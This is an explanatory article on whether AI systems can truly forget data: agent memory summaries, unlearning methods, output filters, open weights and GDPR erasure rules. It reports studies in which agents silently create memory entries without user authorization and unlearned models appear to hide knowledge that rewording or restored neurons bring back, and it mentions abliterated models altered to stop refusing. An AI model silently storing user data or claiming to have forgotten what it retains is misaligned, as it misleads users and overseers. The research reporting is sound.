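Claude writes its memories while the user is chatting, so if the user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* describes these memories as individual topics. Anthropic's 30-day limit for removing a deleted chat applies to the chat itself, so a cautious user should also check the saved topics.

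In Claude Tag, a version of Claude for the workplace chat service Slack, a deleted Slack message stays in any Claude transcript that already includes it. During the product's beta test, Anthropic keeps transcripts and memories until somebody deletes them directly.

Users also can't delete a memory they don't know exists. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96 percent of which the system had created silently, without the user's authorization.

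### Secrets that survive in a summary

Saleh and colleagues ran each test in AfterDeleteBench twice to measure what a summary reveals after the original message is deleted. In one run, an agent received an invented secret, summarized its memory and then deleted the message containing the secret. In the other, the agent received a neutral message and went through the same steps. The researchers then asked for the secret in both runs.

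The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It gave the exact secret in 68 percent of 200 cases, and in 64 percent of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and wording. Agents that had never received the secrets recovered none in either set. Agents that kept only raw messages, with no summary, also recovered none after the deletion.

In the first set, the model recovered 136 of the 150 secrets that at least one record had stated in full, but none of the 50 whose parts were spread over several records. Saleh and colleagues tested separately whether splitting a secret protects it, using codes made of a region, a word and a number. They stored the three parts in different records, labeled each part, and gave the model the rule for joining them.

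None of the 1,248 memory states contained the complete code, yet three models (Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3) rebuilt it in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When the researchers left the number out of memory, no model produced the full code, but the models still revealed the region and the word in most cases. A test that counts only complete secrets would miss these partial leaks.

#### Leaks that the scorer missed

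Saleh and colleagues also found that a benchmark can show no leaks when a model is leaking. Their original instructions told models to put the answer inside a nested data field, but the scoring program looked for it one level higher. Mistral and Phi-3 followed the instructions and scored zero, even though their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. After the researchers matched the instructions to the scorer, the official recovery rates on those cases rose to 72 and 75 percent.

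An auditor should therefore search the raw replies before accepting a zero. Even that search would miss a paraphrase.

### Passing a deletion on to the copies

The obvious remedy is to use provenance to delete the summary too. In AfterDeleteBench, every summary lists its source messages, so when a message is deleted, the software can delete each summary that lists it and build a new one from the remaining messages. Recovery of the deleted information fell to zero in every setting where the researchers tried this.

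That result was close to guaranteed, because the benchmark's summaries copy messages word for word and its record of sources is complete by design. Agents in ordinary use paraphrase and may not record their sources. Verbatim copying also makes the recovery rates a poor guide to how often real summaries preserve a secret. In the test by Ameur and colleagues, where a model wrote the memories, fewer than half of the secrets survived verbatim. A paraphrased secret is less likely to leak as an exact string, but it is harder to find and delete.

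Research on agents has paid little attention to forgetting. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored data and 200 with writing it, but only 66 touch on forgetting. Those 66 include systems that merely let memories fade, so fewer still pass a deletion on to derived copies. Ding and colleagues found no work that formally specifies how a deletion should reach dependent records, indexes, summaries and later actions, with proof that nothing remains.

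Provenance records can even make data harder to delete. Some designs store an agent's history in a log that nobody can alter, so that auditors can trace every decision. Removing a record from such a log would break the rule against altering it.

Another difficulty is that deleting a summary with several sources loses information the user wanted to keep. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a graph that links each memory to everything the agent made from it, with a count of how many records depend on it. When a user asks the agent to forget a message, the software immediately adds that message to a blocklist that is checked in every search. It then removes records made only from deleted messages and keeps those that have other sources.

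A summary kept in this way can still contain the deleted fact. The paper's mathematical definition contradicts the procedure it describes, because the definition is stricter and removes every record derived from the message. Rebuilding the summary, as Saleh and colleagues do, removes the deleted fact and keeps the rest, but an agent that writes its summaries with a language model has to run the model again for each one.

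### Replaying a session without the secret

Deleting a record from a running agent's long-term memory does not remove the same information from its current session. The session may still hold it in the conversation so far, summaries of older parts, plans for the agent's next actions and the KV cache (the stored computation for its prompt).

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 280 scripted sessions from three test suites to test whether deleting an agent's memory record stops it from leaking a secret. After the deletion, the agent leaked the secret in 86 to 100 percent of sessions, depending on the suite, exactly as often as when they did nothing.

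With one ordinary question per session, telling the agent to forget reduced leaks to between 0 and 72 percent. But Yao and colleagues also tried six different questions on 30 sessions from each suite, including one that asked the agent what it had been told to forget. In every session, at least one of the six extracted the secret.

A deleted fact can also influence an agent that never mentions it. In another test, a user expressed a preference against one of two similar providers and then withdrew it. Agents that had never been told of the preference chose the other provider 32 percent of the time. Agents that had been told of it chose the other provider every time after the memory record was deleted. They didn't give the reason, so a search of their answers for the preference would have found nothing.

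The proposed remedy is to rerun part of the session. Suppose a session has T steps and the secret enters at step τ. Nothing before step τ can depend on the secret, so the software keeps that part. It returns to the state just before τ, removes the secret from its record of what the agent received, and runs the rest again:

steps to rerun = T − τ + 1

To forget a home address that a user mentioned at step 31 of a 40-step session, the software reruns the last ten steps. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any exact method that can only read saved data and rerun steps must rerun at least that many. Deleting only the secret from the KV cache, which stores the model's computations for earlier text, is faster. But the agent still leaked the secret in up to 93 percent of sessions, because the model had already used it in its computations for later text.

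Replay matched a complete restart in every test, and it recomputed an average of 133 tokens instead of 1,235. The saving depends on the session. In these tests, half of the work after the secret was unrelated to it, and the software could identify which half. As the researchers moved the secret from the start of a session toward the end, the computation needed for replay fell from 91 to 14 percent of that for a restart. In the most favorable setup, replay took three to four seconds, which adds almost nothing to the deletion lag once someone makes the request.

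Replay cannot take back an email the agent has already sent. It also reuses the user's later messages unchanged, although the user might have written something else if the secret had never come up. The software needs a full log of the session, which contains the secret until the operator removes it from the log too.

### Memory, weights and tools together

Deleting a fact from an agent's memory may not remove it for good if the model also learned it in training. The model can output the fact in a new conversation, and the agent can save it as a new memory. Wang and colleagues call this backflow. Backflow can also go from the memory to the model, when a developer trains the model on text that includes old memories.

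Wang and colleagues clean the agent's memory before adjusting the model's weights, so that the training doesn't draw on memories that still contain the deleted fact. The training pushes the model's answers about the deleted data toward those of a randomly initialized model, while reinforcing correct answers on everything else. On medical question sets, they report a 24.8 percent improvement in privacy with accuracy above 90 percent. The method therefore reduces leakage, but the agent is still far from behaving as if it had never been exposed to the data.

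AfterDeleteBench shows that an agent can repeat a deleted secret more often if it saves its answers, even when the model's weights stay fixed. In 76 cases where Qwen had recovered a deleted secret, it produced the secret again in a new session 64 times without saving its answer and all 76 times after saving it. Saving made little difference for Mistral and Phi-3. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact secret prevented the new copy but left the old summary unchanged.

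The evidence that an agent's memory can undo changes to its model's weights is weaker. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied three unlearning methods to each of two models to remove facts about invented authors. Adding a memory store raised the scores on questions about those authors in five of the six combinations, which Lin and colleagues interpret as restored access to the forgotten facts. But they also state that the store held no record of those authors. The scores measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct one, so memories about other authors may have taught the models only the usual phrasing.

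Agents can also fetch deleted material again. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, removed old content from the working context of coding agents, to save money rather than to protect privacy. Repeat reads then rose to as much as 7.5 times their normal share of the agents' file reads, or 10.6 times when the researchers removed content before the agent had used it. The agents fetched deleted content 1.5 to 5 times as often as content left in place.

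The agents did this because they needed the content for their task, so the figures don't predict how often an assistant would look up a deleted address. But they show that clearing an agent's memory achieves little while the agent can still open the source. In the Harlow example, the manager should delete the memo, or withdraw the agent's access to it, before cleaning up the agent's notes.

### Facts that other records give away

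Each of these methods tracks a secret starting from the message that stated it, so they don't help when the agent can infer the secret from messages that never contained it.

Suppose the manager told the agent about Harlow's discount in a message, and has now deleted that message and the summary made from it. Three other messages remain in memory:

- **A:** Harlow's March order comes to £10,000 at list price.
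- **B:** Harlow's invoice for March is £8,200.
- **C:** We took £1,800 off Harlow's March order.

Any two of these messages give the discount. Deleting only A doesn't help, because B and C still add up to the list price. Deleting both A and B works, because the discount can't be calculated from £1,800 alone. Zhang and colleagues call a set of deletions a cut if it removes at least one message from every combination that reveals the secret. The smallest cut here has two messages, so C can stay.

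The MemCut benchmark contains 456 hand-designed secrets placed in 15 invented conversations, which average 2,893 messages each. About eight other messages support each secret without stating it, in an average of 16 different minimal combinations. The smallest set of messages whose removal breaks every combination has three messages on average and never more than five.

Zhang and colleagues measure recovery with a multiple-choice question. In native recovery, the assistant searches its own memory and answers, which shows what it can find. In residual recovery, the same model is given every surviving record that came from the supporting messages or the original disclosure, which shows what can still be inferred from its memory.

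They first deleted each disclosure and everything derived from it. They then attempted a cleanup in which the system searched its memory with the user's request, collected 20 candidate messages, and had a language model choose ten more to delete. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered, as ranges across four language models.

| Memory system | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
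|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches single messages | 57–60 | 96–99 | 8–11 | 41–46 |
| Searches whole sessions | 17–29 | 97–99 | 4–11 | 54–64 |
| MemoryBank | 40–44 | 93–99 | 13–17 | 72–76 |
| Nemori | 53–65 | 85–94 | 25–33 | 52–57 |
| LightMem | 63–77 | 89–94 | 20–23 | 39–43 |

After the ten extra deletions, the memories still held enough information to recover 39 to 76 percent of the secrets. A user who questioned the assistant would have found far fewer. In one setup that searched single messages, 44.3 percent of the secrets were still recoverable, but ordinary questions revealed only 10.3 percent, so they missed about three quarters of what could be recovered.

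Ten deletions were enough to prevent any of the secrets from being worked out, but the cleanup failed, mainly because the search didn't find the right messages. In one case, the secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Working this out requires four facts, which are the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the husband's job. Two messages support each fact, so deleting both messages for any one of them is enough to protect the secret.

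The first 20 candidates included two of these eight messages, each from a different link. The model deleted both, but neither link was broken because its other message remained. With 30 candidates, the second message about the hiring appeared, but the model did not delete it. The model deleted both messages for a link only with 50 candidates, and only for the marriage.

The same pattern held in tests on 144 of the secrets. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 60 while still deleting ten lowered residual recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Deleting all 20 original candidates instead of ten lowered it by at most 6.5 points.

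These rates apply to secrets that the researchers deliberately surrounded with clues. Nobody has measured how often real conversations contain such clues. Residual recovery also assumes that the reader receives all the relevant records together and sees the right answer among the options, which makes the task easier than an open question. However, the models recovered nothing without the supporting messages and the disclosure, so they were not just guessing.

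### Should a request to forget cover inferred facts?

One view is that an agent has failed to forget a fact if it can still infer it from other records. A person who asks an assistant to forget a diagnosis or a confidential deal wants to stop others from learning it, and it hardly matters to them which records reveal it. Agents also make inference much easier. A colleague is unlikely to read through 2,893 messages looking for clues, but an agent can search them in seconds. Saleh and colleagues similarly count a correct recovery of a secret as a disclosure, even if an agent that never received the secret could have produced it too.

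The opposing answer applies the never-exposed standard. If the manager had never mentioned the discount, the memory would still contain the order, the invoice and the price reduction. On this view, the deletion is complete once the disclosure and everything derived from it are gone, so the 85 to 99 percent residual recovery at that stage in MemCut doesn't count as a failure.

Deleting extra messages also destroys useful records. In the three systems that write summaries, with two of the language models, about 64 percent of the extra messages chosen for deletion had nothing to do with the secret. Even messages that are related to it may be needed for the company's accounts or belong to somebody else. The choice of what else to delete can also hint at the missing fact, as Chakraborty and colleagues warn about databases.

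The second answer is a better default, because a user who asks an agent to forget one sentence has not agreed to lose an invoice. But the agent shouldn't report that it has forgotten the discount when it can still calculate it. It could show the manager the messages that reveal the discount and offer to delete enough of them that it can no longer do so.

If the agent keeps every record and is told not to draw the conclusion, only that instruction enforces the restriction. In tests by Yao and colleagues, agents restricted in this way revealed the secret every time the researchers tried all six questions.

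## Can data be removed from a trained model?

Cleaning up notes, summaries and session logs doesn't remove data from a model already trained on it. In the Harlow example, the company fine-tuned a model on the shared folder that held the memo. It can replace that model, adjust it or filter its answers. Replacement costs the most, but it is the only option certain to end the memo's influence.

### Why the memo has no single location

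Training software takes a small batch of text, calculates how badly the model predicts it (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The small number η sets the size of the step. A single batch that includes the memo can therefore change billions of weights.

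Even if the company recorded how the memo changed the weights, subtracting that change later would not remove all of the memo's influence, as *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains. The software calculates the next gradient from weights that the memo has already altered, so every later step depends on the memo a little. The software also shuffles the data randomly and often runs many calculations in parallel without a fixed order, so two runs on the same files produce different weights. Comparing a model trained with the memo to one trained without it therefore doesn't isolate the memo's effect either.

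Research on individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found one neuron that makes a model more likely to answer "John" to two unrelated questions, one about a program that cracks passwords and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. Switching it off to remove one fact would weaken the other. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Even a perfect map of where a model recalls Harlow's discount would not show which file it learned the discount from, since several emails may also have mentioned it.

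### Training again without the data

The surest method is to delete the data from the training files and train a new model from scratch. Bourtoule and colleagues consider unlearning successful only if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the data. They compare distributions because training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models.

A company may be able to repeat a small fine-tuning job overnight, but training a large model from scratch can take months. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to make retraining cheaper:

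1. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within each shard, the developer divides the data into slices. The model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, and the software saves the weights before adding each slice.
3. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an item, the developer returns to the weights saved just before its slice came in, removes the item, and repeats the later steps for that one model.

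If the training data is split into 20 shards and a separate model is trained on each, an item affects only one model, or 5 percent of the training work. If each shard is split into ten slices that are added one at a time, the first training step processes one slice and the last processes all ten, so each shard takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work. The work needed to delete an item depends on which slice it is in.

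| Position of the item | Work repeated in its shard | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Last slice | 10 of 55 units | 0.9% |
| Average over all slices | 38.5 of 55 units | 3.5% |
| First slice | 55 of 55 units | 5% |

For S shards and R slices, the average share is (1/S) × (2/3 + 1/(3R)). Adding slices reduces this share by less than a third, because the part in brackets never falls below two thirds. Doubling the number of shards halves the share, but each model then learns from less data.

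The savings shrink when requests arrive together. If K requests fall at random across S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards, eight requests affect about 34 percent of them and 60 requests affect about 95 percent, so the measured gains were smaller than the table suggests. Using 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues achieved a 4.63-fold speed-up in retraining for eight requests on a set of shopping records, and a 2.45-fold speed-up for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 categories, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36-fold, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

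Starting every shard's model from the same model, already trained on public images, reduced the loss of accuracy. With ten shards, the loss in top-five accuracy on a different image set fell below one percentage point. But the guarantee then covers only data added after that initial training, so it doesn't protect someone whose photograph was in the public set.

SISA also suits image classifiers better than chatbots. Classifiers can vote on a label, but 20 language models would each have to learn to write from a twentieth of the text, and the provider would have to run all of them for every answer. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), a more recent application, also uses image classifiers.

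#### Deleting an adapter

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can make later removal simpler by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original model's weights fixed. If only the adapter was trained on the memo, deleting the adapter file restores the original model exactly.

This works only if the original model never trained on the memo. Developers sometimes merge an adapter into the main weights to make the model run faster, and in that case they also need an untouched copy of the original to go back to. If the adapter was trained on the whole shared folder, deleting it also removes everything else the company taught it. The company would then have to train a new adapter on the folder without the memo, which still takes much less computing than retraining the main model. If it had a separate adapter for each customer, it could delete only Harlow's.

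### Training the model to forget

Approximate unlearning trains the existing model a little further so that it stops giving certain answers. The developer assembles a "forget set" of examples to remove and usually a "retain set" of examples to protect.

Let p be the probability the model gives to the answer it should forget. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, which makes the answer more likely. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimizes

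L = log p

averaged over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. As p approaches zero, log p goes on falling, so the training always has a reason to push further. Because the same weights also produce grammar and unrelated facts, a long run can ruin the model, and the developer has to guess when to stop.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a built-in brake. It compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

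L = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods behave identically. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.002 when it is a thousandth as likely. With a smaller β, the multiplier falls more slowly. NPO therefore does less damage to other knowledge, but it also nearly stops changing the model once the answer has become unlikely, whether or not the model has lost the information behind it.

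Developers often add the ordinary training loss on the retain set to either formula. This protects the knowledge in those examples, but unlearning can still damage other knowledge. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and Fleming, 2025) looked for damage that standard benchmarks miss. In the worst setting, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7 percent of test questions that the original model could answer.

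How much unlearning damages the knowledge a model should keep depends partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms tested, models that stored the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to keep.

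Methods can also fail by making a model forget too little. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a small model treated with NPO often repeated the original answer almost word for word. Training the same model to refuse, instead of using NPO, prevented direct leaks but produced repeated phrases and meaningless fragments. *EvoMU* (2026) compared several methods and found that, when removing a tenth of the authors in a test set, some greatly reduced the model's general ability, while others preserved it but removed too little.

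A test that counts only leaks can give a good score to a model that unlearning has broken. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports that a team at Hefei University of Technology applied an existing unlearning method to a model that can read images. When asked which city a person lived in, the model repeated a single word, and it gave the same word when asked about the hair color of someone in a photograph.

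### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that passes the standard tests has really forgotten. Microsoft Research wrote in a blog post about the work, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026), that information can look forgotten and still be recoverable.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They then tried to remove the data about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors from the model.

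The main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the remaining authors. For each question, the software compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a correct one. A statistical test then estimates how likely the observed difference between the models, or a larger one, would be if they behaved alike. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a score above 0.1 counts as a pass, according to *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026).

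For the leakage test, a second language model used eight general styles to reword the 40 questions about two authors, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks.

| Method | Forget quality (2, 10 and 20 authors) | Leakage under varied questioning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919, 0.965, 0.942 | 72.8% |
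| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999, 0.924, 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919, 0.988, 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the topic | 0.765, 0.466, 0.581 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

Three methods scored at least 0.919 throughout, but models treated with them leaked only 12 to 15 points less than the untreated model. Direct rewordings alone produced leaks in 77.5 to 82.5 percent of cases, so elaborate questioning wasn't necessary.

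The leakage figures probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta and colleagues compare them with a model that had not undergone unlearning, but not with one that had never been trained on text about the two authors. In the example they print, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on text about him could have guessed that from his name.

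The scoring was also imperfect. A person who checked ten answers without seeing the scores agreed with the scorer on seven. The scorer had counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. The study shows that a model can have a high forget quality and still give the right answers, but it doesn't show what share of the 73 to 84 percent came from memory.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95 percent of answers, and the rate was zero for all four methods in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The test measured word overlap with a reference answer, so if the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic would have counted as forgetting.

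### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. If unlearning had erased the facts, relearning some would not bring back the rest. Accuracy on the rest recovered to 88 percent of its original level, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

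A newer study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined the weights directly. It tested published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide that knowledge rather than remove it. The following figures come from 新智元. The benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 percent, the level of random guessing, when they had to pick a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

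Gradient ascent, NPO and two related methods seemed to block the answer near the end of the model's calculation, after the model had computed it. Other methods seemed to disrupt the calculation whenever the model processed text about cybersecurity. After K-FADE or CUT was applied, the model ranked the right answer first only 32 to 47 percent of the time. Canceling a single shift in the model's internal signals raised that to 72 to 84 percent. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed answers back to first place.

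*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports a similar gap on other benchmarks. Some models reproduced almost none of a text in their answers, but a separately trained decoder could still recover significant passages from their intermediate calculations.

Ordinary use can also bring back facts that were meant to be removed. Benchmarks often record only the model's most likely answer, while chatbots usually generate words partly at random. *Leak@k* measures the chance that a fact appears at least once in k answers, and finds that leaks persist across removal methods and benchmarks. If each answer independently had a 2 percent chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 100 answers would reveal it is about 87 percent.

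*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports the strongest recent result in favor of approximate unlearning. Its method, PINT, lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0 to 27.6 percent, and its score on general knowledge by only 0.2 points. After PINT removed facts about fictional authors from a model, the model gave plausible alternatives, as a retrained model does. This is closer to how a model never exposed to the facts would behave than a refusal, which reveals that there was something to forget. But Shone and Dunlap found multiple-choice scores near 25 percent in models that had kept the knowledge, so the 27.6 percent score is not enough to tell whether PINT erased it.

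The Hefei team's own method trains a model to decline questions about selected people and filters out the weight changes that conflict most with knowledge worth keeping. According to 王, the treated models were less able to repeat the personal details accurately, even when the researchers tried to extract them, and still answered questions about medical images. The team's leader, Shi Zenglin, acknowledges that a model that answers "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse.

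These experiments mostly remove knowledge of a topic or a set of invented people. Removing one real document is harder to define, because the model may have learned the same facts elsewhere. For now, a company that has to be sure the memo no longer affects its model should retrain the model without it, and use approximate unlearning to reduce leaks in the meantime.

### Filters that leave the weights alone

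A provider can also block an answer before the user sees it. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer and Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements about him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and the company lifted that block.

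This kind of filter can take effect within minutes, so it is useful while a slower remedy is under way. But it also blocks output about everyone who shares the name, and it can miss a description that identifies the person without naming them. The provider has to keep a list of what to block, which preserves part of the data. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

*Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning* (2025) replaces the simple list with four language-model agents that check and revise each draft answer in turn. It reports better results on three benchmarks than methods that change the weights. Every answer requires extra computation, and the original model still produces the unwanted text internally.

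The two methods that change only the prompt did worst in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues. One gives the model examples with deliberately wrong answers alongside each question, and the other adds a short sequence of learned numbers that steers the model away from the topic. Their forget quality scores were 0.405 and 0.266, respectively, for removing data about two authors, and 0.006 and 0.001 for 20 authors.

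### Models that look facts up

Developers could avoid much of the problem by keeping facts out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that learns from its training text how to write and when to consult a database. The database stores facts as short entries, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." Training doesn't reward the model for predicting these facts from memory, so it does little to store them in the weights. An operator can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry. On the TOFU benchmark, this removed information about the chosen authors without harming other knowledge.

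In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked whether deleted facts survived in the weights. They asked each question with the full database, then with the relevant entry and its known aliases deleted, and finally with the database switched off as well. A correct answer in the last case must come from the weights or a guess, and only 0.11 percent of 12,228 tests produced one.

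With the database on, the model still answered 0.7 percent of questions about deleted facts when it used the original database, and 13.6 percent when it used small databases that the researchers had filled with near-duplicates. For example, after they deleted the entry for the US capital, the model could find another that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the government. The 13.6 percent is high given that the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly when nothing was missing.

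As with the salary database in the first section, most of these leaks are not failures of deletion, because the entry about the seat of government existed independently of the deleted one. An operator who wants to keep a fact from users also has to find such entries. The audited system also returned the closest remaining entry even when it was a poor match. Returning nothing in those cases might reduce the leaks, but it could also lead the model to give fewer correct answers.

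The approach can't be applied to existing models, because a developer has to annotate the training text and train the model from scratch. The audited model had 382 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and the tests covered single facts, not passages of prose or a writer's style. Within those limits, a deletion takes effect as soon as the database stops returning the entry.

### Waiting for the next model

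If a provider neither retrains nor adjusts a model, the training data stays in use until the provider retires the model. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude 3 Sonnet on data up to August 2023, released it in March 2024 and retired it in July 2025. It trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on data up to April 2024, released it in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025.

Suppose a publisher deleted a page at the start of September 2023, just after the earlier model's data ended. If that model had learned from the page, it could have gone on using it for almost 23 months. A page deleted at the end of March 2024 would have been out of use after about 16 months, provided the later model's training data left it out. A page deleted just after April 2024 could have stayed in use for about 18 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired. The deletion lag for this line of models was therefore about 16 to 23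 months, several times the six months in the Harlow table.

The wait was shorter for many users, because they switched to newer models as these came out. It could also be longer, because a developer may train a new model on an old snapshot of the web that still contains the page. Retiring a model doesn't destroy its weights. In 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, so data that a retired model learned is no longer in use but still exists. Whether those stored weights count as personal data is a legal question.

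### Why nobody can recall open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Downloaded copies run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch them off or change them. They keep working after the model disappears from a website, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and GEITje-7B, and the developer often doesn't know who has them.

Users also modify the weights and publish the results. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that they have been altered to no longer refuse requests. Some have had millions of downloads. Each may retain what the original model learned, and a developer who removes the original has no control over these copies. The same kind of editing might undo unlearning that works by teaching a model to refuse.

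Publishing a corrected version of a model can reduce the privacy of the person who asked for the deletion. Users who compare it with the original may be able to tell what the developer removed. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* found that unlearning can make it easier to tell whether a text was in the training data, and even to reconstruct parts of it.

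## What does the law require, and by when?

In the European Union, a person can often make a company erase data about them. The GDPR protects people, so it doesn't cover Harlow's discount as such. But if the memo also names Harlow's buyer, Dana Reid, and records her private phone number and a remark that she is looking for another job, those details are personal data. The supplier decides why and how to use them, so it is the "controller" under the GDPR.

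### The duties in the GDPR

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The first ground listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* is that the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Reid could probably rely on this once Harlow is no longer a customer. The other grounds are that the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis, the person successfully objects, the controller processed the data unlawfully, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

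A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. If Reid and the supplier were suing each other, the supplier could keep the memo as evidence. Similarly, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats during its dispute with the New York Times.

Article 18 lets a person ask for restriction instead of erasure. It applies while the company checks data that the person says is wrong, or while it considers an objection. It also applies if the processing was unlawful but the person prefers restriction to erasure, or if the company no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim. The company may go on storing restricted data, but with few exceptions it needs the person's consent to do anything else with it. The supplier would therefore have to keep the memo's chunks out of searches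 and stop serving cached answers based on them. It can't block a single passage in a model's weights in the same way, so it would have to filter the model's answers or stop using the model.

Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure or restriction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the controller made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Each recipient then needs time to act.

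### A deadline for answering

Article 12 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell the person what it has done about a request without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. The controller can take two more months for complex or numerous requests, but it must tell the person about the extension, and the reasons for it, within the first month. If it refuses a request, it must also say so within a month.

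If Reid asks for erasure on 3 March, the supplier has to answer by 3 April, or by 3 June with an extension. If it deletes the memo and writes to her on 20 March, it has answered in time, but the agent's weekly summary may still mention her job search. If it does, the supplier has not finished erasing her data, because Article 17 covers the summary too. The GDPR sets no number of days for finishing the erasure. The supplier could also erase everything within an hour and still break the law by replying in May without having announced an extension.

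The one-month limit is therefore a poor guide to how long data stays in use. A company that tracks its replies and sends every one within 30 days may still not know how long its systems go on using the data.

### What regulators found in 2025

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, examined how organizations handle erasure in practice. Its report, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), draws on answers from 764 organizations to questions from 32 regulators. Nearly two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as average.

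Most of these organizations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70 percent received fewer than ten a year. Seventeen authorities raised concerns about missing or incomplete procedures. Some companies had trouble finding all the data a request covered, and one believed that, by default, the right to erasure did not cover personal data in emails. Others treated closing an account as erasure but kept the account's data on their own systems.

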